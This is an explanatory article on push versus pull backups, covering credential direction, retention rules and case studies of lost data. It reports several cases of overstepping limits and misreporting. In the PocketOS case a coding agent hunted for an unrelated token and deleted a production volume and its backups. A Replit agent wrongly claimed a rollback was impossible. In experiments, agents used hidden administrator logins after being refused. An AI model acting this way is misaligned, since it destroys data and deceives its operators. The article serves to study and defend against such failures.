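# Push and pull backups: which system should hold credentials to the other

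## What do push and pull mean, and who has to trust whom?

A backup is a second copy of data, kept on separate storage so that an organisation can recover after a disk fails, a program corrupts a table or somebody deletes the wrong thing. The production system is the live machines, databases and cloud accounts that do the organisation's work. The backup system is the machines, storage and accounts that hold the copies, along with the people or programs that administer them. To move data between the two systems, at least one must hold a credential (a password, key or token) that the other accepts, and that credential often allows much more than copying. System administrators have long argued over which side should hold it. The argument matters more now that companies also give administrator accounts to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands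 themselves.

Suppose a small company has a backup server and a database server that holds its customers' orders. An administrator account has full control of the database server but no login on the backup server. An engineer usually uses the account, but sometimes an AI agent uses it to install updates or free up disk space.

In a push backup, the production system holds a credential for the backup system and uses it to write copies there. For example, a nightly job on the database server exports the orders, logs in to the backup server and saves the file. In a pull backup, the backup system holds a credential for the production system and uses it to read the data. The nightly job then runs on the backup server, which logs in to the database server and copies the orders to its own disks. Plakar's *Push or pull backups?*, a guide to a backup program that works either way, makes the difference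 look small. With three servers and one backup host, an administrator enters the backup host's address on each server for push, or the three servers' addresses on the backup host for pull.

Anyone with full control of a machine can read any key on its disk. Under push, the engineer or the agent can therefore take the backup credential and use it for whatever it permits, including deletion unless someone has ruled that out. Under pull, the database server holds no such key, but the backup server holds one that opens the database server. Users raise both risks in a thread on the forum of Duplicacy, another backup program. The thread, *Protection against Ransomware by Pulling Backups*, opens with a user who worries that an attacker on the source machine would find the password there and delete every remote backup. Another user replies that a store able to pull must be a computer that can run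 programs, so it is open to attack like any other, and that it would have access to the original unencrypted files. A third objects that production could encrypt the files before handing them over (source-side encryption), though Duplicacy would need new code to work that way. They disagree about the direction of trust, meaning which of the two systems can harm the other with the credentials it holds.

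### Copies and their deletion

A snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. Many storage systems save space by recording only the parts that differ from the live data. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) note in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that such snapshots are often unusable once the base data is unavailable. A snapshot on the database server's own disk therefore helps after a bad edit but may be worthless if the disk is lost.

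A backup's retention period is how long the rules require it to be kept, and pruning is deleting old backups under those rules. UrBackup, an open-source backup server, prunes between 3 and 4 a.m. by default, according to Raiber (2022) in *Administration Manual for UrBackup Server 2.5.x*. If disk usage is over quota at that time, the server deletes more old backups, where it can, until usage is back under the quota.

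Append-only access lets a credential add new copies but not delete or overwrite existing ones. It restricts only that credential, so another credential on the same store may still be able to delete everything. A retention lock is a storage setting that prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. The lock applies to the copy itself, so even the backup system's own administrators can't delete it early.

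### Connection, credential and deletion

In everyday use, "push" and "pull" cover three facts: which side opens the network connection, whose credential authorises the transfer, and which side decides what to delete. BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* defines the terms mainly by which side connects. In push mode the client connects to the backup server, while pull mode is for people who need the server to connect to the client or prefer the server to start the run. Plakar's *Should you push or pull backups* defines them by which machine starts the job. These definitions agree for the company's nightly export, because one machine does everything, but they often differ in real tools.

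Bareos, an open-source backup suite, has a Director that schedules jobs, a File Daemon on each machine with data to protect, and a Storage Daemon that writes the copies. Bareos' *Network setup* describes a control channel for orders and a data channel for the backup data. By default, the Director connects to the File Daemon to start the job, and the File Daemon then connects to the Storage Daemon to send the data, so an ordinary backup already involves one connection into production and one out of it. An administrator can reverse either connection, and the Director still schedules the jobs. The arrows in Bareos' network diagrams show which program opens each connection, which is not necessarily the direction the data flows.

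In UrBackup, the direction of the connection is more clearly separate from everything else. Its server determines when a machine is due for a backup, requests a list of files, downloads the new and changed ones, and later deletes old backups. Raiber writes that the server opens all connections on a local network. Over the internet, the client opens them all, with an extra shared key in the handshake. The client still accepts commands only from a server whose credential it has stored, and the server still determines what to fetch and delete. An internet backup is therefore still a pull in terms of the credential that authorises reading the files, even though the client opens the connection as it would in a push.

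BorgBackup documents a stranger mixture, in which the backup server opens the connection to production, but the backup program runs on production and sends its copies back through that connection. Because production writes the copies, even though a firewall log would show a pull, the damage it could do depends on what the receiving program accepts. The manual's example sets that program to append-only and leaves pruning to the backup server or a more privileged client.

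The choice between push and pull can also determine which machine decides what to delete. zrepl's *Overview & Terminology* describes a tool that copies snapshots between machines running the ZFS file system. The active side connects, copies the snapshots, and then prunes snapshots on both the sender and the receiver. The passive side answers requests after checking permissions. If the company used zrepl to push, a job on the database server would prune the copies on the backup server, whereas with pull, a job on the backup server would prune the snapshots on the database server. Taking the snapshots does not depend on the direction.

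Some designs put credentials on both sides. In *Dedicated Repository Host*, the manual for pgBackRest, a PostgreSQL backup tool, the administrator creates backups and expires old ones on the machine that stores them, but runs restores on the database machine. Each machine has a key to the other that can only be used to run pgBackRest. This limits what a thief could do with a key, but the thief could still run any operation that pgBackRest allows.

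The definitions of push backup and pull backup depend on which system holds the credential because, of the three facts, that one best indicates the possible damage. Which system opens the connection also matters, since a machine that accepts no incoming connections exposes less to attackers. Some recovery vaults go further and open a link only while a copy is running. Dirvish's *Push versus Pull backups*, a wiki page for an older tool that pulls, says the backup server should have no user logins or network services. On deletion, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that backup settings be managed centrally and that servers and clients be unable to change their own. A machine can push its data under that rule, but somebody else has to set how long the copies are kept.

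### Reasons other than security

Many administrators choose between push and pull without thinking about sabotage. Laptops are the standard case for push, because a backup server cannot reach a laptop that is switched off, while the laptop can start a backup when it wakes. *ZFS Orchestration Tools*, by Klara, a firm that supports ZFS, gives this example along with network address translation, which lets many machines share one public address and makes outgoing connections easier than incoming ones. Firewalls that allow outgoing connections but block incoming ones have a similar effect. Dirvish allows push as an exception for some Windows machines that cannot act as servers.

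Pull appeals to people who run many machines because one schedule covers all of them. Plakar adds that the backup passphrases can stay in one place and that production systems need less software. Pull also makes load easier to manage. Dirvish backs up one machine at a time, which keeps the network usable, and can store a single copy of the files that twenty similar laptops have in common. UrBackup runs at most ten backups at once by default, and an administrator can slow it down during office hours. Klara notes that after an outage of the backup server, a pulling server catches up at its own pace, whereas pushing machines would have failed repeatedly and might then all try at once.

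Push can overwrite newer data when the second machine is also a standby that can take over. Suppose the database server goes down and the standby starts accepting orders. When the database server returns, its scheduled job will try to push old data over the new. The attempt fails by default, according to Klara, but a job in force mode overwrites whatever the standby has recorded in the meantime.

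Some of these reasons, such as laptops and address translation, concern how the machines connect rather than who should hold the credential, and several pull tools can handle them. UrBackup has an internet mode, while Bareos and Bacula, a similar suite, let the client open a connection to the Director, which then starts the job as usual. In Bareos, these connections stay open all the time, whereas the Director would otherwise connect only when it had work to do. For a machine behind a strict firewall, Bareos also offers a "passive client" that never opens a connection. A company whose laptops have to open the connection can therefore still leave scheduling and pruning to the backup server.

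### The rights on each side

The word "access" is too vague for comparing designs. The company's database server could have any of five rights on the store, and the backup server could have any of four on the database server. Each of these rights has a legitimate use.

| Holder | Right | Honest use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, on the store | Create | Add tonight's copy | Fill the store with junk |
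| | Read | Fetch a copy for a restore | Steal old data, including records since removed from production |
| | Overwrite | Update a copy in place | Replace a good copy with a bad one |
| | Delete | Free up space | Destroy the copies |
| | Change retention | Adjust to new rules or costs | Shorten the period and let pruning destroy the copies |
| Backup system, on production | Read | Copy the orders | Steal the data, and any passwords stored beside it |
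| | Take a snapshot | Fix one moment to copy from | Use up the disk with snapshots that nobody removes |
| | Write | Put data back in a restore | Plant altered data or programs |
| | Run commands | Start the export | Anything the login permits |

Whether the right to create backups is safe depends on the pruning rule. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number of them, because an attacker could otherwise overwrite the store by sending a series of corrupted backups in quick succession. If the company's store keeps the latest seven copies, an attacker can clear out every good one by sending seven worthless ones in a single evening, without requesting a deletion. Changing the retention settings can also remove backups indirectly, and NCSC lists such changes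 alongside mass deletion requests as events that should raise an alert.

Read access is also powerful, because a complete backup of a machine includes its login keys. Dirvish concludes that whoever compromises the backup server compromises every client. Under push, encrypting data on the client before sending it removes much of this danger, because the backup server cannot read what it stores. The BorgBackup manual describes this as the program's usual arrangement, in which clients need not trust the server. It also warns that a pulling server with a root login, which gives unrestricted control, "could cause unlimited damage to the client". A more restricted login could reduce the damage, but tools differ in how far the login can be restricted before the backup stops working.

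### Four ways for things to go wrong

The mildest case is an honest mistake by a production administrator. The engineer might mean to clear a test database but delete the orders instead, or the agent, told to free up space, might run a cleanup on the directory that holds the backups. Chandramouli and Hibbard's warning about badly controlled privileged access covers mistakes as well as attacks. The backup store can't distinguish a mistake from an attack, because both come with a valid credential.

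A hostile or misdirected administrator is more persistent. An employee with a grudge, a thief with the engineer's password, or an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document it was reading may look for the backups on purpose, try each key on the machine, and try again after a refusal. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's data and sell back the means to read it, so they have a motive to destroy the backups first. NCSC recommends that the backup service refuse destructive requests from every customer account, whether a person or software is using it. In exceptional cases, the customer would authorise the deletion through a separate channel, so an intruder would have to break into a second system as well.

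An intruder may instead start from the backup server, or that server's administrator may turn hostile. Either way, the backup copies are at risk unless a retention lock holds. Under pull, the database server is also at risk, and how much depends on the rights listed in the lower half of the table.

Last, both systems may be compromised together, and a single break-in can be enough. If the company's engineer looks after both machines and keeps the logins for both on one laptop, anyone who steals that laptop, or any agent that runs on it, has every right in the table at once. Separating the two servers' credentials doesn't prevent this. Chandramouli and Hibbard want recovery copies of sensitive data kept out of the reach of regular IT staff and accessible only to a very small group, with credentials they use for nothing else. A company with one engineer would have to find somebody else to hold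 those credentials.

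## How have AI agents and administrators come to delete the backups along with the data?

In the best-documented losses, one credential could delete both the data and the backups, and whoever held it deleted both, sometimes with a single command. Since 2025, several of these losses have involved AI coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. A day after PocketOS lost its production data, its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

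The coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

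When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the action itself is not in doubt, because Crane and Railway both published the same command.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, because Railway stored them in the same volume. In December 2026, Railway's manual page *Backups* still included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". The backups share unchanged data with the live volume, and a customer can restore them only into the same project and environment. PocketOS had neither pushed nor pulled these copies, because they had never left production. Anyone with permission to delete the volume could therefore also delete all its backups.

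The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though some reports give other dates. In his post, written on a Saturday, Crane says that it happened "yesterday" and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, gives 27 April. A news item with a similar title, *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday.

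At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

Railway recovered the database soon afterwards. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The agent's request had also removed the ordinary backups from view in the customer's dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that the customer now has all its data back. Some later reports describe part of the data as permanently lost, which matches Crane's first post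 but not Railway's later statement. Railway had a reputation to protect, but it carried out the recovery and was in the best position to know.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment, and that this one covered the whole account because the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss. However, Abdelwahab does not mention a token that could only manage domains, which is what Crane had wanted.

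Before the incident, deletions made through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but those made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a staff member confirmed the two-day grace period.

PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that it did not control and may not have known about, and other Railway customers could not count on the same help. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, a customer deleted a volume through the same API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee called that deletion immediate and permanent. Another customer, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had deleted the tables inside a database and asked for the help that PocketOS had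 received. Someone replied that the two cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot to guard against the deletion of a whole volume.

A copy pulled by a separate system outside PocketOS's Railway account would have survived, because the agent's token gave no access to machines elsewhere. If PocketOS had run its backup server on Railway under the same account, the agent could have used the token to delete that server's volume too.

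### A Terraform command at DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, who looked after the platform, describes this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he chose to manage them together to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

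Both sites depended on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so on 26 February 2026 Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began to build a second set. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file from his previous computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent then said that running Terraform's destroy command would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

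The command deleted the database and its automated snapshots, along with the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. AWS support confirmed that the request was to delete everything. The agent had used the AWS access on Grigorev's computer, which was enough to delete both the database and its backups.

AWS support then found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account. Staff restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. By then, Grigorev had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. As with PocketOS, the provider held the surviving copy.

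A separate system that pulled the data out of the AWS account each night would have kept its copies. After the deletion, Grigorev added backups that Terraform does not manage and put some of them in a separate file store that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He also switched on deletion protection, though he notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off from the command line. These measures would stop a repeat of the same accident, but they offer less protection against an agent or intruder who has full control of the AWS account and searches for the copies.

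### A live database in the place of a disposable one

In July 2026, an agent emptied a production database but had no control over the copies kept elsewhere. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that compares the structure a program expects with the one the database has. Prisma needs a "shadow database" for this, a scratch area where it can rebuild everything from the beginning. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead.

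Prisma explains that its tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt. The tool therefore dropped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian report on the case, lists user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools among the losses. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated description, so two tables missing from it disappeared completely. The agent noticed what had happened and told the developer it was to blame. Most of the content was recovered from backups and other sources.

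The credential in this case was a database login with permission to change and delete tables. Such a login gives no access to a copy on another machine, so a pulled backup would have survived. A person can make the same mistake. In summer 2026, Railway customer azarapersi reported in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* that they had typed the production address into the same Prisma setting and lost every table.

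### A lost television season

Stories of rogue AI agents are now so familiar that people may blame an agent too soon. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the claim, in which unnamed sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server and that many hundreds of days of work had been lost. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI.

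TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI had been involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the underlying problem was a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. They had planned to premiere it on 22 November (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*), but TV4 postponed it to 2027.

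TV4 has not published which credential the person used or how the backup worked. If the backup had already stopped producing usable copies, switching between push and pull would not have helped, since either kind of job can fail unnoticed. Regular test restores are a better safeguard against this. After his own loss, Grigorev set up a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it.

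### Counts and experiments

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They judged 344 to be verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of them with no outside attacker, and counted 65 cases in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources. Their employer, Cyera, sells security products for AI agents and so has an interest in the problem looking large. They also used a language model to sort the reports before people reviewed them, and their three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188. The count shows that such deletions happen repeatedly, but it does not separate out the cases in which the backups were deleted too.

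Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) apply stricter rules in *The Agent Incident Registry* and link every record to a source with a supporting quotation. Its 487 records include successful attacks and laboratory demonstrations. In 92 of them the system failed without any adversary, and 87 of those failures did real harm. People rarely report failures that harm nobody, so the high share doesn't mean that agents usually cause harm when they fail. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot supply failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

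A third study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Of these, 39% involved deletion and 44% involved harmful writing, such as replacing real content with made-up data. Where a report said whether the owner could recover the files, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. A nightly backup job will copy a damaged file like any other, and if nobody notices the damage until the retention period has passed, the last good copy will be gone.

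Experiments can measure how often agents destroy data because, unlike incident reports, they also count the runs in which nothing is lost. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested six small open-weight models on an imitation online shop. They ran 9,468 trials across nine database systems and checked whether each system's own features could undo the damage. In 392 trials, the agent permanently destroyed data that it should have left alone. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, which the researchers had placed beside the original.

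Most of the agents that deleted this copy were following an instruction. In one task, the instruction was to remove everything except the five tables the application used. In another, it was to reduce disk usage at once because the disk was 95% full. A second copy of the largest table looks like waste to an agent with that request, and it might well look the same to an engineer. The models were much smaller than those in the PocketOS and Supabase cases, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. But a backup that looks redundant will be at risk from any administrator who has to free up space.

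Kaya and colleagues also tested whether agents would use a credential that nobody had given them. They hid an administrator's login in one of the application's tables and gave the agents only limited rights. Agents used the login in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. The overall rate is low because few agents came across the login. In trials where the model saw it, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34.

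### Storm-0501

In August 2025, Microsoft described an attack by a ransom group it calls Storm-0501 on a large company with several subsidiaries. The group already had administrator rights over part of the company's internal network and used them to take over a server that copied staff accounts from the internal directory to Microsoft's cloud. It then tried to log in to the cloud with privileged accounts, but its first attempts failed because those accounts required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

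The group then moved through the internal network to another such server, which served a different subsidiary's cloud directory. It found an account there that belonged to no person, held the highest administrator role and had no second authentication factor registered. The group reset the account's password on the internal network, waited for the server to copy the new password to the cloud, and logged in. The cloud service then prompted the group to register its own second factor. After finding a company machine from which the cloud would accept the login, the group made itself owner of all the company's subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

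As owner, the group copied the company's data out, then deleted disk snapshots, restore points for virtual machines, storage accounts and the containers that held backups. Some deletions failed because the company had set locks and immutability policies (rules that forbid changing or deleting stored data). The group removed several of these protections and deleted the data they had covered, but others stayed in place. It encrypted the remaining data with a new key and deleted the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the company could recover it. Finally, the group used an employee's account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

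Microsoft says its security software covered too little of the company's network, but it sells that software and so has a commercial reason to stress the gap. Its list of the operations the group used is more useful here, because each was an ordinary administrative request made with a valid credential.

Whether a pulled copy would have survived depends on who could log in to the backup system. If its administrators used accounts from the same internal directory, the group could have reset their passwords as well. Moving the copies to another of the company's cloud directories would not have been enough either, because the group crossed between two of them through the internal network. The backup system would have needed its own accounts, with no link to the internal directory.

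### Where direction would have mattered

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost their backups because one credential controlled both the data and the copies. Storm-0501 had to work harder to gain the same kind of control. In the two agent cases, the company recovered its data from a copy held by a provider whose systems the agent could not control. Kaya and colleagues draw the same lesson from those two losses and from an earlier one in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked.

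A copy in a separate account would have survived the commands that the agents sent to Railway and AWS, whether production had pushed it there or another system had pulled it. The choice between push and pull matters when an agent or intruder looks for more credentials. The PocketOS agent searched unrelated files until it found a token that worked. If production had pushed its backups, one of those files could have contained a key to the backup store, and the store would have been safe only if the key gave append-only access or something else blocked the deletion. Production would have held no such key if another system had pulled the backups.

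Pull backups would have made no difference if the same administrator still controlled the backup system. Storm-0501 could have taken over a pull backup server that accepted logins from the company's directory, and the PocketOS agent could have deleted one that ran under the same Railway account. If Grigorev had added a pull backup server to the same Terraform project at DataTalks.Club, the destroy command would have removed it along with the database.

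## What does a pull backup take out of production's hands, and what does it leave?

Suppose the company with the orders database runs its backup server in a separate account with its own logins, and nobody who administers the database server can log in to it. With a pull backup, production then cannot directly delete the copies. But production still supplies the data, so an administrator there can spoil future copies.

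### One night's pull

At 1 a.m., the database server exports the orders to a directory on its own disk. At 2 a.m., a scheduler on the backup server starts the pull. An administrator on the database server cannot change when the pull runs, because its schedule exists only on the backup server.

The backup server logs in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, with a private key that is stored only on its own disk. The database server holds the matching public key, which it uses to verify the backup server's identity but which can't be used to log in anywhere. An administrator can tie that public key to a single command, and SSH then runs only that command, even if the client requests a different one. Arch Linux's *rrsync(1)* documents a suitable script, which comes with the file-copying program rsync. When the script is given the option `-ro` and the name of a directory, it allows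 only reading from that directory. Because a key restricted in this way cannot start the export, the database server has to start it itself an hour earlier.

rsync fetches the files that are new or have changed since the previous night. The backup server then takes a snapshot of its updated copy, so that later runs can change the working copy without affecting what the snapshot preserves. Finally, it deletes any snapshot more than 30 days old, following a rule in its own configuration.

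ZFS machines can do the same with whole file systems. *low trust zfs replication on truenas* (2025) describes two machines that run TrueNAS, a storage operating system, and back each other up. The copies on one machine had to survive even if an attacker took complete control of the other. TrueNAS could already pull, but it normally logged in to the source as a privileged user. The best built-in alternative was an ordinary user who could run the `zfs` command with administrator rights, which the paper still considers too broad because that command can also write. It instead uses an account with no administrator rights and two ZFS permissions, "send" and "hold". The "send" permission lets the backup machine read a snapshot out, and "hold" lets it protect a snapshot from deletion.

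Someone with full control of the company's database server could delete the export, the database and the account that the backup server logs in to, but that access would not let them delete last night's copy on the backup server. A reply in the TrueNAS forum thread *Replication Privacy/Security Questions* recommends pull for this reason.

This assumes that production has no other route to the backup server. The engineer may have saved the backup server's password on the database server, or made the backup disk available there as a shared folder to simplify restores. One participant in another TrueNAS thread, *Protect replication backup from bad actors*, uses the backup machine as a standby that must be ready to take over, so it runs the same exposed services as the main machine, and the participant considers it no more secure. A flaw in the software that reads production's files could also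 let an attacker into the backup server.

### Who decides what zrepl deletes

zrepl makes a clean comparison, because the machine that starts the job prunes both sides. According to zrepl's *Pruning Policies*, an administrator writes two sets of "keep" rules, one for the sender's snapshots and one for the receiver's. Once the copying has either finished or permanently failed, zrepl destroys every snapshot that no rule keeps.

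In a zrepl push job, the pruning rules for both the sender and the receiver are in a configuration file on production. An administrator there could replace the receiver's rules with one that keeps only the latest snapshot. The next run would make the backup server destroy all the others, and the request would look like ordinary pruning. The damage would be limited to that machine's own copies, because zrepl confines each pushing client to a separate part of the receiver's storage.

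A pull job's configuration file is on the backup server, where production's administrator cannot edit it. But someone who took over the backup server could change the rules to destroy the local snapshots that production relies on for quick repairs.

A backup server that is switched off for a long time can also fill production's disk, because production keeps taking snapshots and nothing prunes them until the pull job reconnects. zrepl's documentation suggests push for anyone who thinks such an outage is likely. Alternatively, a separate job on production can prune the snapshots, but it may delete some that the backup server has not yet fetched. bzfs, another ZFS copying tool, commonly uses separate scheduled jobs to prune the source and the destination, so each machine can apply its own rules to its own snapshots.

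### What production can still do

The simplest remaining attack is to stop the backups. An administrator on production can block the backup server's address, delete its login or switch off the nightly export. With ZFS, they can also destroy every snapshot and bookmark (a marker of the last point copied) on production, so the next incremental copy has no starting point. None of this affects the existing copies, but the backup administrator might try to fix a broken ZFS chain by deleting the received file system and starting again, which would destroy them.

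Bad data can do more harm than no data, because the backup run appears to succeed. An attacker on production could leave an empty file where the export should be, or encrypt the orders before the export starts. Virus Bulletin's *'RansomWeb' ransomware targets companies' databases* (2015) describes a slow version of this attack, which the Swiss security firm High-Tech Bridge had investigated. The attackers changed a website's code to encrypt data on its way into the database and decrypt it on its way out, so the site kept working normally. According to SC Media, they encrypted only the most critical fields and kept the key on a remote server. SecurityWeek reports that the victim was a financial company and that the encryption went on for six months while new backups replaced the old ones. The attackers then removed the key, and the site went down.

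High-Tech Bridge mentioned at least two such cases, and Virus Bulletin could not tell how common the technique was. The attackers needed no rights over the backups. A pull job would have copied the encrypted fields just as a push job would.

An administrator can also hide data from the backup server. In a zrepl pull, the configuration on production lists the file systems it offers to clients, as zrepl's *Job Types in Detail* explains. If somebody removes the orders from that list, the backup server stops receiving them. With rsync, moving the export out of the readable directory has the same effect. The missing files remain in earlier copies only until those copies expire.

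Some backup jobs also copy deletions. rsync's `--delete` option removes files from the receiving side if they no longer exist on the sending side. If the company's backup server kept one mirror of production and no snapshots, orders deleted on production would also disappear from the backup the following night. Whoever deleted them would need no credential for the backup server, because its own job would carry out the deletion. *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how Google's engineers protect data, says that live replicas that synchronise automatically will probably pass on a mistaken deletion before anyone can isolate the problem.

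Nightly snapshots on the backup server solve this for rsync, because a mirrored deletion changes only the working copy. ZFS can mirror the deletion of the snapshots themselves. According to FreeBSD's *zfs receive(8)*, a forced receive of an incremental replication stream destroys any snapshots and file systems on the receiver that do not exist on the sender. A user in *Pull replication snapshot management* relies on this to keep the two sides the same and confirms that it works. An incremental stream has to start from the newest snapshot on the receiver, so an attacker on production would need to keep that one. If they deleted all the older ones, the next pull would destroy the backup server's copies too. A company that wants to protect its backups from production's administrators has to leave this mode off.

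The manual page *rsync(1)* describes two partial safeguards. If the sending side reports a read error, rsync cancels all deletions for that run, in case a failing disk has made files seem to disappear. The `--max-delete` option limits the number of deletions, and rsync skips any beyond the limit and exits with error code 25. Neither safeguard helps if an attacker overwrites files without renaming them, because rsync treats the overwrites as ordinary changes.

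### How long the last good copy lasts

In each of these attacks, production cannot delete the good copies, but the backup server will eventually prune them itself. The last good copy survives only if:

**detection time + reaction time < retention period**

Detection time runs from the damage until somebody notices it. Reaction time runs from then until somebody stops the pruning or moves a good copy to safety.

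Suppose the company keeps each nightly copy for 30 days. The backup server makes a good copy on day 0, and later that day an attacker starts corrupting the orders. If somebody notices on day 20, the store holds 20 damaged copies and 10 good ones. The last good copy will expire on day 30, so the company has 10 days to react. If the staff spend 12 days working out when the damage began and leave pruning running, they will lose that copy. They should suspend pruning before they investigate, which only the backup server's administrator can do.

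If nobody notices until day 35, the store holds the copies from days 6 to 35, all of them damaged. The last good copy disappeared five days earlier. The company should also allow a day's margin in these calculations, because if damage occurs just before a nightly run, the last good copy is already almost a day old.

Even the copy rescued on day 20 lacks the orders customers placed in the meantime. The company would have to combine the old copy with whatever was still sound in the current database. Google warns that this makes a restore much more complicated.

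Google's experience suggests that 30 days is often too short. In a study of 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. Google also found that people reported or detected most hijacked accounts and data integrity problems within 60 days. Google has a very large number of users who might notice missing data, so these figures are only a rough guide for a small company.

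A longer retention period does not require a copy for every day. NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. A sample configuration in zrepl's documentation keeps all snapshots from the latest hour, then one an hour for a day, one a day for 35 days and one every 30 days for another 180. That covers about 216 days with 65 snapshots, plus those from the latest hour. Under NCSC's example, the company that noticed on day 35 would still have a monthly copy from before the damage, though it might be up to a month older than the lost daily one. The victim of the six-month RansomWeb attack would also have had clean copies, but without the last half-year of records.

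### Counting copies and counting days

Keeping the latest 30 copies and keeping copies for 30 days give the same result if exactly one copy arrives every night. An attacker on production can try to disrupt that schedule by stopping the copies or sending too many. The table compares four retention rules, each starting with 30 good nightly copies.

| Pruning rule | Production blocks all new backups | Production floods the store |
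|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest 30 copies | All 30 stay | 30 new copies replace them, however quickly they arrive |
| Keep copies for 30 calendar days | All expire within 30 days | They last their full time, if the disk has room |
| Keep copies for 30 days on which a backup ran | All 30 stay | They last for 30 more backup days, if the disk has room |
| Delete the oldest when the disk is nearly full | All 30 stay | They disappear as fast as junk fills the disk |

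NCSC's advice to keep backups for a fixed time deals with the flood. But if it is applied literally, an attacker can block new backups and wait for the good copies to expire. Some tools therefore combine the two approaches. pgBackRest can keep full backups for a set number of days, but according to EDB's *Retention Policy*, it always keeps at least one older than the limit. With a 30-day limit and backups that are 25, 35 and 45 days old, it would delete only the oldest. The third rule in the table comes from the backup company Veeam. In *Deleting old full copies*, a product manager told Lukasz M. that the free and workstation versions of its program count only the days on which a backup ran when deciding which backups have expired.

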